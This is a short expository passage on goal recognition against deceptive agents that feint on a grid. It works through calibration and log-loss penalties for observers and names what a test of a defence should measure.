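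An observer is calibrated if, for example, the goals she gives a probability of 80 per cent turn out to be the real goal about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a fifth of agents feint, and the observer sees one on the left of the grid after 13 steps. The naive observer gives A a probability of 0.9975 but is right only 80 per cent of the time. A common penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the observer gave to the real goal. The naive observer's average penalty is about 1.2, which is worse than the 0.69 of a blind observer who always gives each goal a half, even though the naive observer guesses right far more often. An observer who knows the share of feints gives A a probability of 0.8, and her average penalty is 0.50. However, she is calibrated only for that mix. If just 5 per cent of agents feint, she still gives A 0.8 but is right 95 per cent of the time. Calibration alone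 isn't enough, since the blind observer is perfectly calibrated whenever the two goals are equally common.

A test of a defence should measure its computing time, the delay before the observer can act, and any effect on honest agents. It should also measure how much the defence lowers the deceiver's payoff. In the equilibrium on the grid, a longer detour can lower that payoff without making the observer any more accurate, so a test that recorded only accuracy would miss the benefit.
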